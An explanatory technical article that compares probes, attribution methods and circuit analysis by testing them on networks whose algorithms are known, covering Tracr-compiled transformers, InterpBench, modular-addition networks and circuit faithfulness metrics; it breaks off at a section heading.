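# Comparing probes, attribution methods and circuit analysis on tasks with known algorithms

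## What probes, attribution methods and circuit analysis measure

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Developers choose an architecture, training data and a training objective, but they don't write the procedure the network follows. Training produces it by adjusting the network's weights, which may number in the billions, until the outputs are good. Anyone with access to the network can inspect every weight and intermediate result, but these numbers don't explain how the network works, and nobody has a complete explanation for a large network.

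Much of the work uses three kinds of tools, each suited to a different question. A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. It shows whether they can recover that quantity from the activations. An attribution method scores how much each input feature, such as a word or a pixel, contributed to one output. In circuit analysis, researchers try to find which parts of the network compute the output, and how. They propose a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections, as the part that carries out the task.

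Attribution became prominent first. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes how it dominated the field when most networks were classifiers and most users wanted to know why an image had received a particular label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the main period of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers tested layer after layer for syntactic categories, sentence length and similar properties. Work on circuits began in image models around 2020, and *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) dates the shift to whole circuits in language models to 2022. Researchers still use the older methods, so they may well apply all three to the same network and get results that are hard to reconcile.

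### Inside a transformer

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a network to compute (a² + b) mod 113, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112 and "mod 113" means the remainder after division by 113. For a = 12 and b = 5, a² is 144, the sum is 149 and the answer is 36.

Their network is a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one. In the arithmetic network, every number has its own token, and each input consists of a, b and a final token P, which stands for the modulus and never changes. The token for 12 is an arbitrary symbol that doesn't encode its value, so the network has to learn any arithmetic it does during training.

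The network first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another through it.

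A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to the various positions it can draw on, mixes their contents in those proportions and adds the result to the stream. The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time, multiplying the vector by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function and multiplying again. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at any position after the last layer is therefore a plain sum:

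final vector = embedding + everything the attention heads added + everything the MLPs added

The last step, the unembedding, turns this vector into one score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. The arithmetic network gives its answer at the position of P. Information about a and b can reach that position only through attention heads, because no other part of a transformer moves information between positions.

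Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes for each input, including the vectors in the residual stream and the outputs of individual heads and neurons. A gradient is how fast the output would change if one particular number changed slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, while many attribution methods use gradients with respect to the inputs.

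### Ablation and the interchange intervention

An intermediate variable is a quantity that an algorithm computes on the way from input to output. In (a² + b) mod 113, the obvious one is a² mod 113, which is 31 when a = 12. Such a variable is decodable if a probe of a stated kind can read it from the network's activations, whether or not the network uses it. It is causally used if changing it inside the network changes the output in the way the algorithm predicts. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) refers to this distinction in its title, and reserves "computed" for quantities that play a causal part in forming the answer.

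To show that a network uses the information it carries, researchers have to interfere with the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. Suppose one component carries x + y and another carries z. On the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. Setting the z component to zero changes the output from 6 to 3, while setting it to the average digit, 4.5, changes the output to 7.5. Both results show that the component affects the output, but the size and direction of the change depend on the replacement value, and neither result shows that the component held z.

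An interchange intervention is a sharper test. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but gives a chosen component the value it has on another input, the source. Geiger and colleagues take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source and swap in the component that supposedly carries x + y. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean the swap had no effect, and 15 would mean the component carried the whole answer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the operation for any causal model, so a researcher can make the same swap in the hypothesised algorithm and the network and compare their outputs. The hypothesis passes if the outputs agree for every pair of inputs.

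The method also works on language. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) give the example of copying activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. They caution that such a swap reveals only what differs between the two prompts. It doesn't reveal which part of the network determines that the answer should be a city, because both prompts require one.

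### One network, three results

To probe the arithmetic network for a², a researcher collects the activations at some point, say the residual stream at the position of P, for many pairs of a and b. The researcher labels each activation vector with the correct value of a² mod 113. There are 57 possible labels, since n and 113 − n have the same square mod 113. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry of the result and picks the label with the highest score. The researcher fits the probe on some of the pairs and measures its accuracy on the rest. The network's weights do not change, which is why Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers. They describe a probe as a test of whether a given part of the model contains any information about some factor.

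High accuracy for a² shows that a probe can recover a² from the activation, but it does not show that the network squares a. The activation may only identify which number a was, and the probe may have learned the table of squares during its own training. A probe may likewise recover b², which the formula never uses, because the network has to carry b in some form to add it. Lepori and colleagues used b² as a check for this reason. Low accuracy can also mislead, since the network may represent a² in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

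Given a single input, such as (12, 5, P) with the answer 36, an attribution method returns a score for each of the three tokens. The scores for a and b should both be substantial, because any change to b changes the answer, and so does any change to a except a switch to 101, which has the same square mod 113. The right score for P depends on what the method compares the input with. P is the same in every input, so it cannot explain why the answer is 36 rather than 37, but deleting it would break the calculation.

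Gradient-based scores can also mislead because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the embedding of 12, while replacing 12 with another token may change the embedding a lot. Sharkey and colleagues note that many gradient methods give only a first-order approximation of the ideal attribution, and that this approximation is sometimes poor.

Even perfect attribution scores would not identify the algorithm, because a network that had memorised the answers for all 12,769 pairs of a and b would depend on the same two tokens. Geiger and colleagues show the same limit with scores for internal neurons. They specified the weights of a network that adds four numbers, in which one neuron holds the sum of the first two and another the sum of the last two. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, gives each neuron a score of 7. They do not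 count this as a flaw in the method. A single number per component cannot show that the two neurons add different inputs.

Circuit analysis is meant to supply that missing information. For the arithmetic network, a complete analysis would identify the attention heads that bring a and b to the position of P, the neurons that produce a², and the components that add b and take the remainder. Researchers test such an analysis with interventions. They can measure the circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything else and checking how well the circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour. They can also test a single part with an interchange intervention, which replaces its activation on a base input with its activation on a source input. If the base is (12, 5), with the answer 36, and the source is (20, 7), with the answer 68, swapping in the component for a² should produce 61 + 5 = 66,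 because the remainder of 20² is 61.

A circuit can be wrong because it omits parts that matter or includes parts that do not. The complete network is a perfectly faithful circuit for anything it does, but it is uninformative. Ablation can also hide a part's importance. Yao and Prakash describe heads in the language model GPT-2 small that become active only when a researcher ablates the heads that normally perform that function. A circuit may also contain the right parts but describe them incorrectly. In the arithmetic network, a component that carried a before it was squared would also yield 66 in the swap. Comparing a = 12 with a = 101 would separate the two descriptions, since a component that holds only a² has the same value for both.

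### Why a known algorithm provides an answer key

On an ordinary trained network, most of these mistakes would go unnoticed. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one, and they list convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. In one case, human annotators found very different meanings for the same directions in the activation space of the language model BERT, depending on which dataset the example sentences came from. Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the network's parameters. When two tools disagree about an ordinary network, nobody can tell which one is wrong. Agreement between them is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive because both tools can make the same error.

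Good performance on a task does not show which algorithm a network uses, because different algorithms can produce identical outputs. Lepori and colleagues trained a network on (a² − b²) mod 113, which can also be computed as (a + b) × (a − b) mod 113. Both methods always give the right answer, so only examining the network's internals could show which one it used. Sometimes a network learns a method that nobody expected. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition using a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Anyone who had judged interpretability tools against the schoolbook method would have rejected a tool that correctly described this network.

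Another option is to judge a tool by its usefulness, for instance by whether its findings let an engineer change the network's behaviour as intended. This is a fair test of usefulness, but as Barez and colleagues point out, claiming that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than claiming to have identified the mechanism behind it.

Researchers therefore study networks whose algorithm they already know, because they built it in, enforced it in training or established it by reverse engineering. They can then mark a tool's answer right or wrong. Geiger and colleagues give a small example, a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three internal neurons hold i + j, i + j + k and k. A probe reads i + j from the first neuron without error, but that neuron doesn't affect the output, because the designers gave it an output weight of zero. The output comes entirely from the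 neuron that holds i + j + k. If the network's design were unknown, the probe's result would look like evidence that the network first adds i and j.

The formula (a² + b) mod 113 specifies what the network should output and suggests a² as an intermediate variable, but it is not an answer key in this sense until someone confirms that the trained network computes a² on the way to its output. Working with networks small enough to have a key also has a drawback. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a focus on toy models may reward methods that do not carry over to realistic settings. This warning applies mostly to successes, because a tool that gives the wrong answer about a network of three neurons already gives us little reason to trust it on one with billions of weights.

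## Obtaining a network whose algorithm is known

Checking an interpretability method's results requires knowing the algorithm the network runs, which may differ from other algorithms that solve the same task. For example, a small transformer trained on modular addition learned to use a Fourier transform rather than adding the numbers and taking the remainder.

### One task, two algorithms

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on (a + b) mod 113 and worked out from its weights how it produced its answers. The network places the numbers around a circle and turns addition into rotation. Its embedding represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets the frequency. The attention heads and the MLP then multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined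 angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last matrices give each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct. With a single frequency, the next-best answer would score about 0.998, very close to the correct one. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel one another elsewhere.

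In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the Clock because people use it to work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. They trained their own networks on addition mod 59 and found that changing the architecture could produce a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

The Pizza also starts by placing the two numbers on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 12 and 1 lies in the direction of half past twelve, and so does the midpoint of 10 and 3. The midpoint of 5 and 8 lies in the opposite direction, towards half past six. All three pairs add up to 1 mod 12, and all three midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which an MLP computes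 easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply its inputs.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is the centre of the clock face, which lies on every line, so the network cannot tell which answer is right. The formulas for the scores differ by one factor, which shrinks to zero for such opposite pairs:

Clock score for c = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

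A network can make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted their Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and the complete network made no errors.

Accuracy therefore could not distinguish the two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues compared gradients instead. For a pair (a, b) and a candidate answer c, they computed how the score of c responds to small changes in the embedding of a, did the same for the embedding of b, and measured how closely the two gradients point in the same direction:

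gradient symmetricity = average over (a, b, c) of cosine similarity(gradient for a, gradient for b)

The Pizza algorithm adds the two embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect, and the gradients for a and b have a similarity of 1. The Clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings, so the gradient for each input depends on the other input, and the two gradients generally differ. On 100 random triples, the similarity was 99.37% for the network with constant attention, whose attention weights are fixed, and 33.36% for the standard transformer. A second measure, based on how much the correct answer's score depends on a − b, separated the networks in the same way.

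Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks between these two designs, with attention that was partly fixed and partly learned. They found a sharp boundary between the two algorithms, though some networks seemed to mix them. The numbers formed circles in only 34.31% of the successful one-layer runs. In the rest, they formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later study. Anyone who trains a network on modular addition and assumes that it runs the Clock will quite often test interpretability methods against the wrong algorithm.

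### Weights set by hand

The surest way to know a network's algorithm is to choose every weight. Geiger and colleagues did this for the three-neuron network whose first neuron holds i + j without affecting the output. The Pizza is also simple enough to build by hand. Zhong and colleagues give a version that approximates the scores with four absolute values per circle. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and eight neurons per circle would be enough.

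The designer of such a network knows what each component holds on every possible input, including any component that holds information the network never uses, and can therefore check a method's results for any component. However, these networks are less realistic than trained ones. Designers have to think of the algorithm first, and they tend to give each neuron one tidy job. Training leaves behind redundant parts and half-finished mechanisms that nobody would think to include.

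### RASP programs compiled by Tracr

Setting weights by hand becomes impractical once an algorithm has several steps. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates this with a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues (2021) designed around the operations a transformer can perform. An elementwise operation computes something at each position separately, as an MLP does. A select operation marks, for each position, which other positions to look at, and an aggregate operation averages the values found there. Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head.

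Lindner and colleagues' main example is frac_prevs, a program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input x a c x, the steps give:

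| Position | Token | is_x | Marks averaged | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

The compiled network alternates two attention layers with two MLPs and has a residual stream of 14 numbers per position. Twelve of these hold the input, which consists of the token's identity, its position and a few constants. The first attention layer does nothing and is there only because the architecture has to begin with one. The first MLP carries out the first line of the program and writes is_x into the thirteenth number. The second attention layer carries out the other two lines and writes frac_prevs into the fourteenth. The second MLP does nothing, and the network reads its output from the frac_prevs entry.

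A tester can use this key to grade tools in detail. A circuit that includes the second MLP or omits the first is wrong. The key also shows where a probe could mislead. The network computes is_x only in the first MLP, but a probe could read is_x from the residual stream before that MLP has run, because it follows from the token's identity, which is already there.

To compile a program, Tracr first builds a graph of the program's operations and lists every value each variable could take. It translates elementwise operations into MLPs, which act as lookup tables or piecewise linear approximations, and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads. Then it assigns these MLPs and attention heads to layers, reserves a separate part of the residual stream for each variable, and assembles the weight matrices.

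The result is almost exact. Softmax attention can't give a position a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 to make the weights of unselected positions negligible. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) points out that Tracr accepts only part of RASP, approximates the elementwise operations and needs a maximum input length. The paper defines a more restricted variant, C-RASP, and proves that its programs compile into standard soft-attention transformers for inputs of any length.

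The bigger problem is that compiled networks are unrealistic. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own part of the residual stream, where it is easy to read. Trained networks, by contrast, are thought to store many features in overlapping directions (superposition). RASP also cannot express computations in which several components each slightly raise or lower the probability of the next word. Lindner and colleagues warn that a tool might rely on the tidy structure of compiled networks, and they advise treating such tests as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that a good method might fail these tests because it relies on properties that only real networks have.

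"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" describes an attempt to make compiled networks more realistic by training a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while all other weights stay fixed. This reduced the network for the program frac_prevs from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting its performance. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but its internal values no longer matched the original's (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8). The original stored each number's target position as a category, with one dimension per position, whereas the compressed network seemed to store it as a single quantity. Training had changed how the network did the task, despite the frozen weights and a penalty for departing from the original's layer outputs, so the source program no longer described the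 network's algorithm exactly.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Another way to get realistic weights is to train the whole network and build the algorithm into the training objective. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced this method under the name interchange intervention training (IIT), which turns the interchange intervention from a test into a training objective. The researcher assigns each variable V of an algorithm H to one or more components of the network N, written Π(V), and training penalises the network when the same swap in both gives different outputs. If swap(M, b, s, V) is the output of M on base input b with V's value from source input s, the loss is:

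IIT loss = sum over b and s of Loss( swap(H, b, s, V), swap(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

The loss function compares two outputs, for instance by cross-entropy or squared error. A separate term trains the network to answer correctly when there is no intervention.

This procedure never swaps components that the researcher has not assigned to a variable, and these can end up affecting the output. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an algorithm that computes 3x + 2 and a network of three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose this component holds 3x + 2, the other two hold x and −x, and the network adds all three. Its answers are always right, because x and −x cancel, and it passes every test in the IIT loss. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, swapping the assigned component gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the algorithm requires.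 But swapping the component that holds x gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the answer for the base input is 5. A tool that correctly reported this component as important would be marked wrong, because the answer key places the component outside the circuit.

Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which they call the strictness loss. It swaps a component U that the researcher has assigned to nothing and requires the answer to stay the same:

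strictness loss = sum over b and s of Loss( correct answer for b, swap(N, b, s, U) )

In the example, the swap that turned 5 into 8 would now increase the loss, so training would push the network to stop using x and −x. Training with both losses is called strict interchange intervention training (SIIT).

Neither version comes with a proof that the network implements the algorithm. The researcher knows only that the two agreed on the swaps in a validation set, not what happens inside each component. If the unit is a whole attention head, the key doesn't specify how the head computes its output. The strictness loss only rules out effects that vary with the input. An unassigned component may still add a constant that later layers depend on, since swapping a constant for itself changes nothing.

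### Building and checking InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to make InterpBench, a public collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. For 85 of them, the algorithm is a RASP program compiled by Tracr. They generated 26 of the programs with GPT-4 and took the other 59 from TracrBench, a set that Thurnherr and Scheurer produced with the help of language models. The tasks include reversing a sequence, removing consecutive duplicates and checking whether numbers are prime. The remaining network follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the name that has appeared only once.

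The compiled network serves as the algorithm H, and a new transformer is trained to match it. Gupta and colleagues gave the new network up to four attention heads per layer, more than the program needs, so that some heads would lie outside the circuit. They assigned each head of the compiled network to a random head in the same layer, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer. They trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until every validation swap gave the required result, whether it involved a component inside or outside the circuit.

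The other 69 program-based networks were trained later, with a different recipe. The first recipe swapped one unassigned component at a time. The later one selects each unassigned component with 50% probability and swaps all the selected ones together, which makes the network less likely to keep a backup component that takes over when another fails. It also combines the three losses into one to make training more stable. These networks came very close to perfect agreement but didn't always reach it. For example, the network that counts how often each token occurs passed 99.6% of the tests that swapped components outside the circuit.

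To check the 16 main networks, Gupta and colleagues replaced each component's activation with its value on another input and counted how often the output changed. In 11 of the 16, every component in the circuit changed the output every time. Outside the circuit, most components had no effect, and none changed more than 9% of outputs. Networks trained with plain IIT failed this check because several components outside the circuit had large effects. Replacing activations with their averages separated the two groups about as well as using values from another input.

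Setting activations to zero separated the circuit's components from the others much less cleanly. In the network that tracks the balance of opening and closing tokens, at least half of the components outside the circuit each changed 75% or more of the outputs when zeroed. In a spam detector, zeroing the circuit's components had no effect, while zeroing one outside component changed 10% of outputs. Gupta and colleagues allow that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The gap in the strictness loss could plausibly explain these results. If an outside component supplies a constant, swapping or averaging its activations leaves the constant in place, but zeroing them removes it.

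Ablating all the outside components at once reduced accuracy more. With average values, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. Accuracy on the two tasks with numerical outputs was 0% and 52.5%, although this depends heavily on how close an answer must be to count as correct. The first network's accuracy rose from 0% to 84.1% when Gupta and colleagues raised the allowed error from 0.05 to 0.25.

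An independent check two years later was more favourable. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took ten of the larger circuits, all from the later batch, and replaced the signals from everything outside them with values from other inputs. The circuits still gave the same answers as the full networks 97.33% to 100% of the time. For a task that swaps neighbouring elements, they also compared the true circuit with altered circuits of the same size. Replacing signals with zeros again caused problems: the standard faithfulness score was higher for the circuit that reproduced the network's answers less well in 71.7% of comparisons, against 1.1% with values from other inputs. They also found that copying InterpBench's listed connections into a connection-based evaluation can lose contributions that the circuit needs, because InterpBench's own evaluation keeps whole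 components.

InterpBench's networks resemble ordinary ones much more than Tracr's do. On one task, Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distribution of each kind of network with that of a normally trained one. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled Tracr network and 0.16 for InterpBench's SIIT network. InterpBench's networks are still very small, and each runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model handles many subtasks. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat the benchmark as a worst-case test, in which a method's failures are more informative than its successes.

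Because the source program specifies what each step is for, the answer key can include a component's role as well as its location. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labels the roles of 163 components in 84 of the circuits this way, so that a tester can grade explanations of them.

The technique can also produce networks that do the same task in different ways. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva used Gupta and colleagues' technique to make 100 variants of each program, all at least 96% accurate, then scored how interchangeable the networks' internal representations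 were between programs. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Such networks make a good control because a tool that gives the same explanation for a sorting network and a counting network has described the task rather than the algorithm.

### Rules planted in a pretrained model

All the networks so far are made from scratch and perform a single task. A researcher who wants a realistic language model can instead finetune a pretrained one (train it further) on examples that follow a chosen rule, such as approving a loan only if the applicant's income is above some threshold.

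Training a model on examples labelled by a known rule does not guarantee that it learns that rule. Suppose the rule depends on income. If the high earners in the training examples have also held their jobs for longer, the model may learn to use length of employment instead, and its answers will look just as accurate. The researcher has to test it on cases where income and length of employment would lead to different answers. Passing this test shows only which inputs the model's decisions depend on. That is enough to evaluate an attribution method but not a proposed circuit, because nobody has specified which components apply the rule.

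*Tracr-Injection* (2025) describes a way to plant an algorithm's intermediate variables in a pretrained language model, as well as its behaviour. The method compiles a RASP program with Tracr and trains the model, layer by layer, to reproduce the compiled network's internal representations. The researcher then has reason to expect particular variables in particular layers. However, the model keeps all its other mechanisms, and without something like the strictness loss, nothing ensures that it relies only on the planted variables.

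### Reverse engineering after ordinary training

The most realistic option is to train a network in the usual way and then work out which algorithm it has learned. How reliable that algorithm is as a reference depends on the evidence that the network uses it, and Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition shows how much evidence this can take.

The matrix that turns the MLP's neurons into answer scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. A formula with a single frequency describes 433 of the 512 neurons well.

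Interventions on the network then tested the formulas. Replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas raised the network's loss by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores seriously harmed the network's performance, and deleting the ten directions from the neurons' output made it do worse than random guessing. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the scores lowered the loss by 70%, though it should have raised the loss if the formulas had left out something essential.

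The known algorithm describes the network only at a particular stage of training. Nanda and colleagues' network first memorised its training examples, and its accuracy on new sums rose only after around 10,000 passes through the data. A tester who stopped training as soon as training accuracy reached 100% would have a network that mostly relied on memorised answers.

This kind of analysis takes a great deal of expert labour. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) automated part of it by reversing Tracr's approach. They rewrote a trained transformer as a RASP program, then used interventions to find a small part of the program that was sufficient for the task. The method often recovered simple, readable programs from small transformers that generalised to inputs longer than those in training. An answer key obtained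 this way depends on interventions, so it is a poor basis for judging whether intervention-based tools work.

In larger networks, the evidence for a circuit soon becomes too weak to use as ground truth. Gupta and colleagues checked the published GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification (the John and Mary task) and found that some components outside it affected the output more than some components inside it. They cite this as a reason to use networks built to contain a known circuit.

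Even the account of modular addition is in dispute. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the Clock and Pizza networks released by Zhong and colleagues, grouping the neurons by frequency. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed the filled disc that results from adding two points on a circle, which is the first step of the Pizza. They conclude that the two networks run the same algorithm and that the Clock, though possible in theory, doesn't arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a single scheme in both. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the network outputs the candidate that the groups have in common. This is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem,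 which identifies a number from its remainders.

Zhong and colleagues' figures partly support the critics. The Clock formula implies a gradient symmetricity of zero when averaged over all pairs, but their Clock network scored 33.36%, so it was never a pure example. However, their Pizza network scored 99.37%, and anyone who claims the two are the same has to explain that difference. A tester can still use these networks, because both sides agree that they work with points on circles at a few frequencies, and can check whether a tool finds them. But if a tool reports that the standard transformer multiplies its two inputs, there is not yet an agreed answer to check that against.

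## Deciding what makes one method better than another

When the algorithm is known, researchers can check a method's answer against it, but many answers are only partly right. For example, a method may find three of a circuit's four connections and add two that don't belong. Researchers grade such answers by several criteria, and a method can do well on any one of them and still be wrong about the network.

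### Recovering the true parts

The most direct criterion compares the answer with the key, component by component or edge by edge. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. Suppose a small network has 10 candidate edges, 4 of them in the true circuit, and a method returns 5 edges, of which 3 are true:

| | True edges | False edges |
|---|---|---|
| Returned | 3 | 2 |
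| Left out | 1 | 4 |

precision = true edges returned / all edges returned = 3/5 = 0.60

recall = true edges returned / all true edges = 3/4 = 0.75

false positive rate = false edges returned / all false edges = 2/6 = 0.33

Precision and recall are easy to inflate separately. A method that returned all 10 edges would have a recall of 1, and one that returned only the edge it scored highest would probably have a precision of 1.

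Many methods give every edge a score and leave the user to choose a cutoff. The ROC curve removes the need to choose one by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every cutoff. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge outscores a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the method in the example ranks the true edges 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th, the true edge comes first in 19 of the 24 pairs of a true and a false edge, and the area is 0.79.

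When true edges are rare, a method can have a good ROC curve but poor precision. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used a reference circuit containing 1,041 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. On that circuit, a method with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would return about 940 true edges and 1,550 false ones, for a precision of 38%.

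These measures also count every component equally, although some matter far more than others. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compares GPT-2 small's circuits for naming the country a capital belongs to and for naming the category a thing belongs to. Although the circuits shared 58% of their combined components, the category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

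### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness measures behaviour directly and doesn't need an answer key. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, such as the margin by which the right answer outscores a wrong one. N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs exactly as well as the network. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components lower m and a circuit may leave them out. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two summaries over a range of circuit sizes. One is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards finding the components that help. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises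 any departure from the network's behaviour and suits someone who wants the whole algorithm.

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still miss a true edge. Suppose the edge that the method missed in the example above is a backup, which carries the same information as an edge the method found. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a minimal case, in which the input X is 0 or 1, two components copy it, and the output Y is 1 if either copy is 1:

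A = X,  B = X,  Y = A or B

A circuit containing only A, with B set to zero, gives the right output for both inputs. Its faithfulness is 1, but it includes only one of the two edges that lead to the output. A circuit containing only B also has a faithfulness of 1, so faithfulness cannot distinguish the two circuits or show that both are wrong.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the study that proposed the GPT-2 circuit for the John and Mary task, added two criteria to deal with such cases. Completeness requires the circuit and the network to keep matching when the same components are removed from both. If F is average performance and K is any set of components in the circuit, this gap should always be small:

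incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(N without K)|

Removing A from the network leaves B, which still produces the right answer, but removing A from the circuit that contains only A leaves nothing, so the output is always 0. This difference shows that the circuit is missing B, the backup.

Minimality requires every component v in the circuit to make a difference after the removal of some set K:

minimality of v = |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

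The set K matters because removing A from the full circuit changes nothing while B can still produce the behaviour. Once B is gone, removing A eliminates the behaviour. But the circuit with A alone is also minimal, so passing the minimality test does not show that a circuit is complete.

GPT-2 small has the same problem on a larger scale. When Wang and colleagues removed all the attention heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the model's margin between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A simple circuit without these backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's margin of 3.56, while the 26-head circuit they proposed was 0.46 away. The simple circuit did badly on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. The 26-head circuit passed those checks, but a search for the most damaging sets found a gap of 3.09. Since 26 heads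 have about 67 million subsets, a good completeness score may only mean that nobody has tested a subset on which the circuit fails.

Backups also cause automatic methods to miss heads. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output. Their method, ACDC, tests edges one at a time and removes an edge if the output barely changes without it. It removed the first head's edge because the second head still produced the output, and then kept the second. A method that ranks heads by gradients found neither, because when both heads are active, a small change to one doesn't affect the output.

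### Rejecting variables the network does not compute

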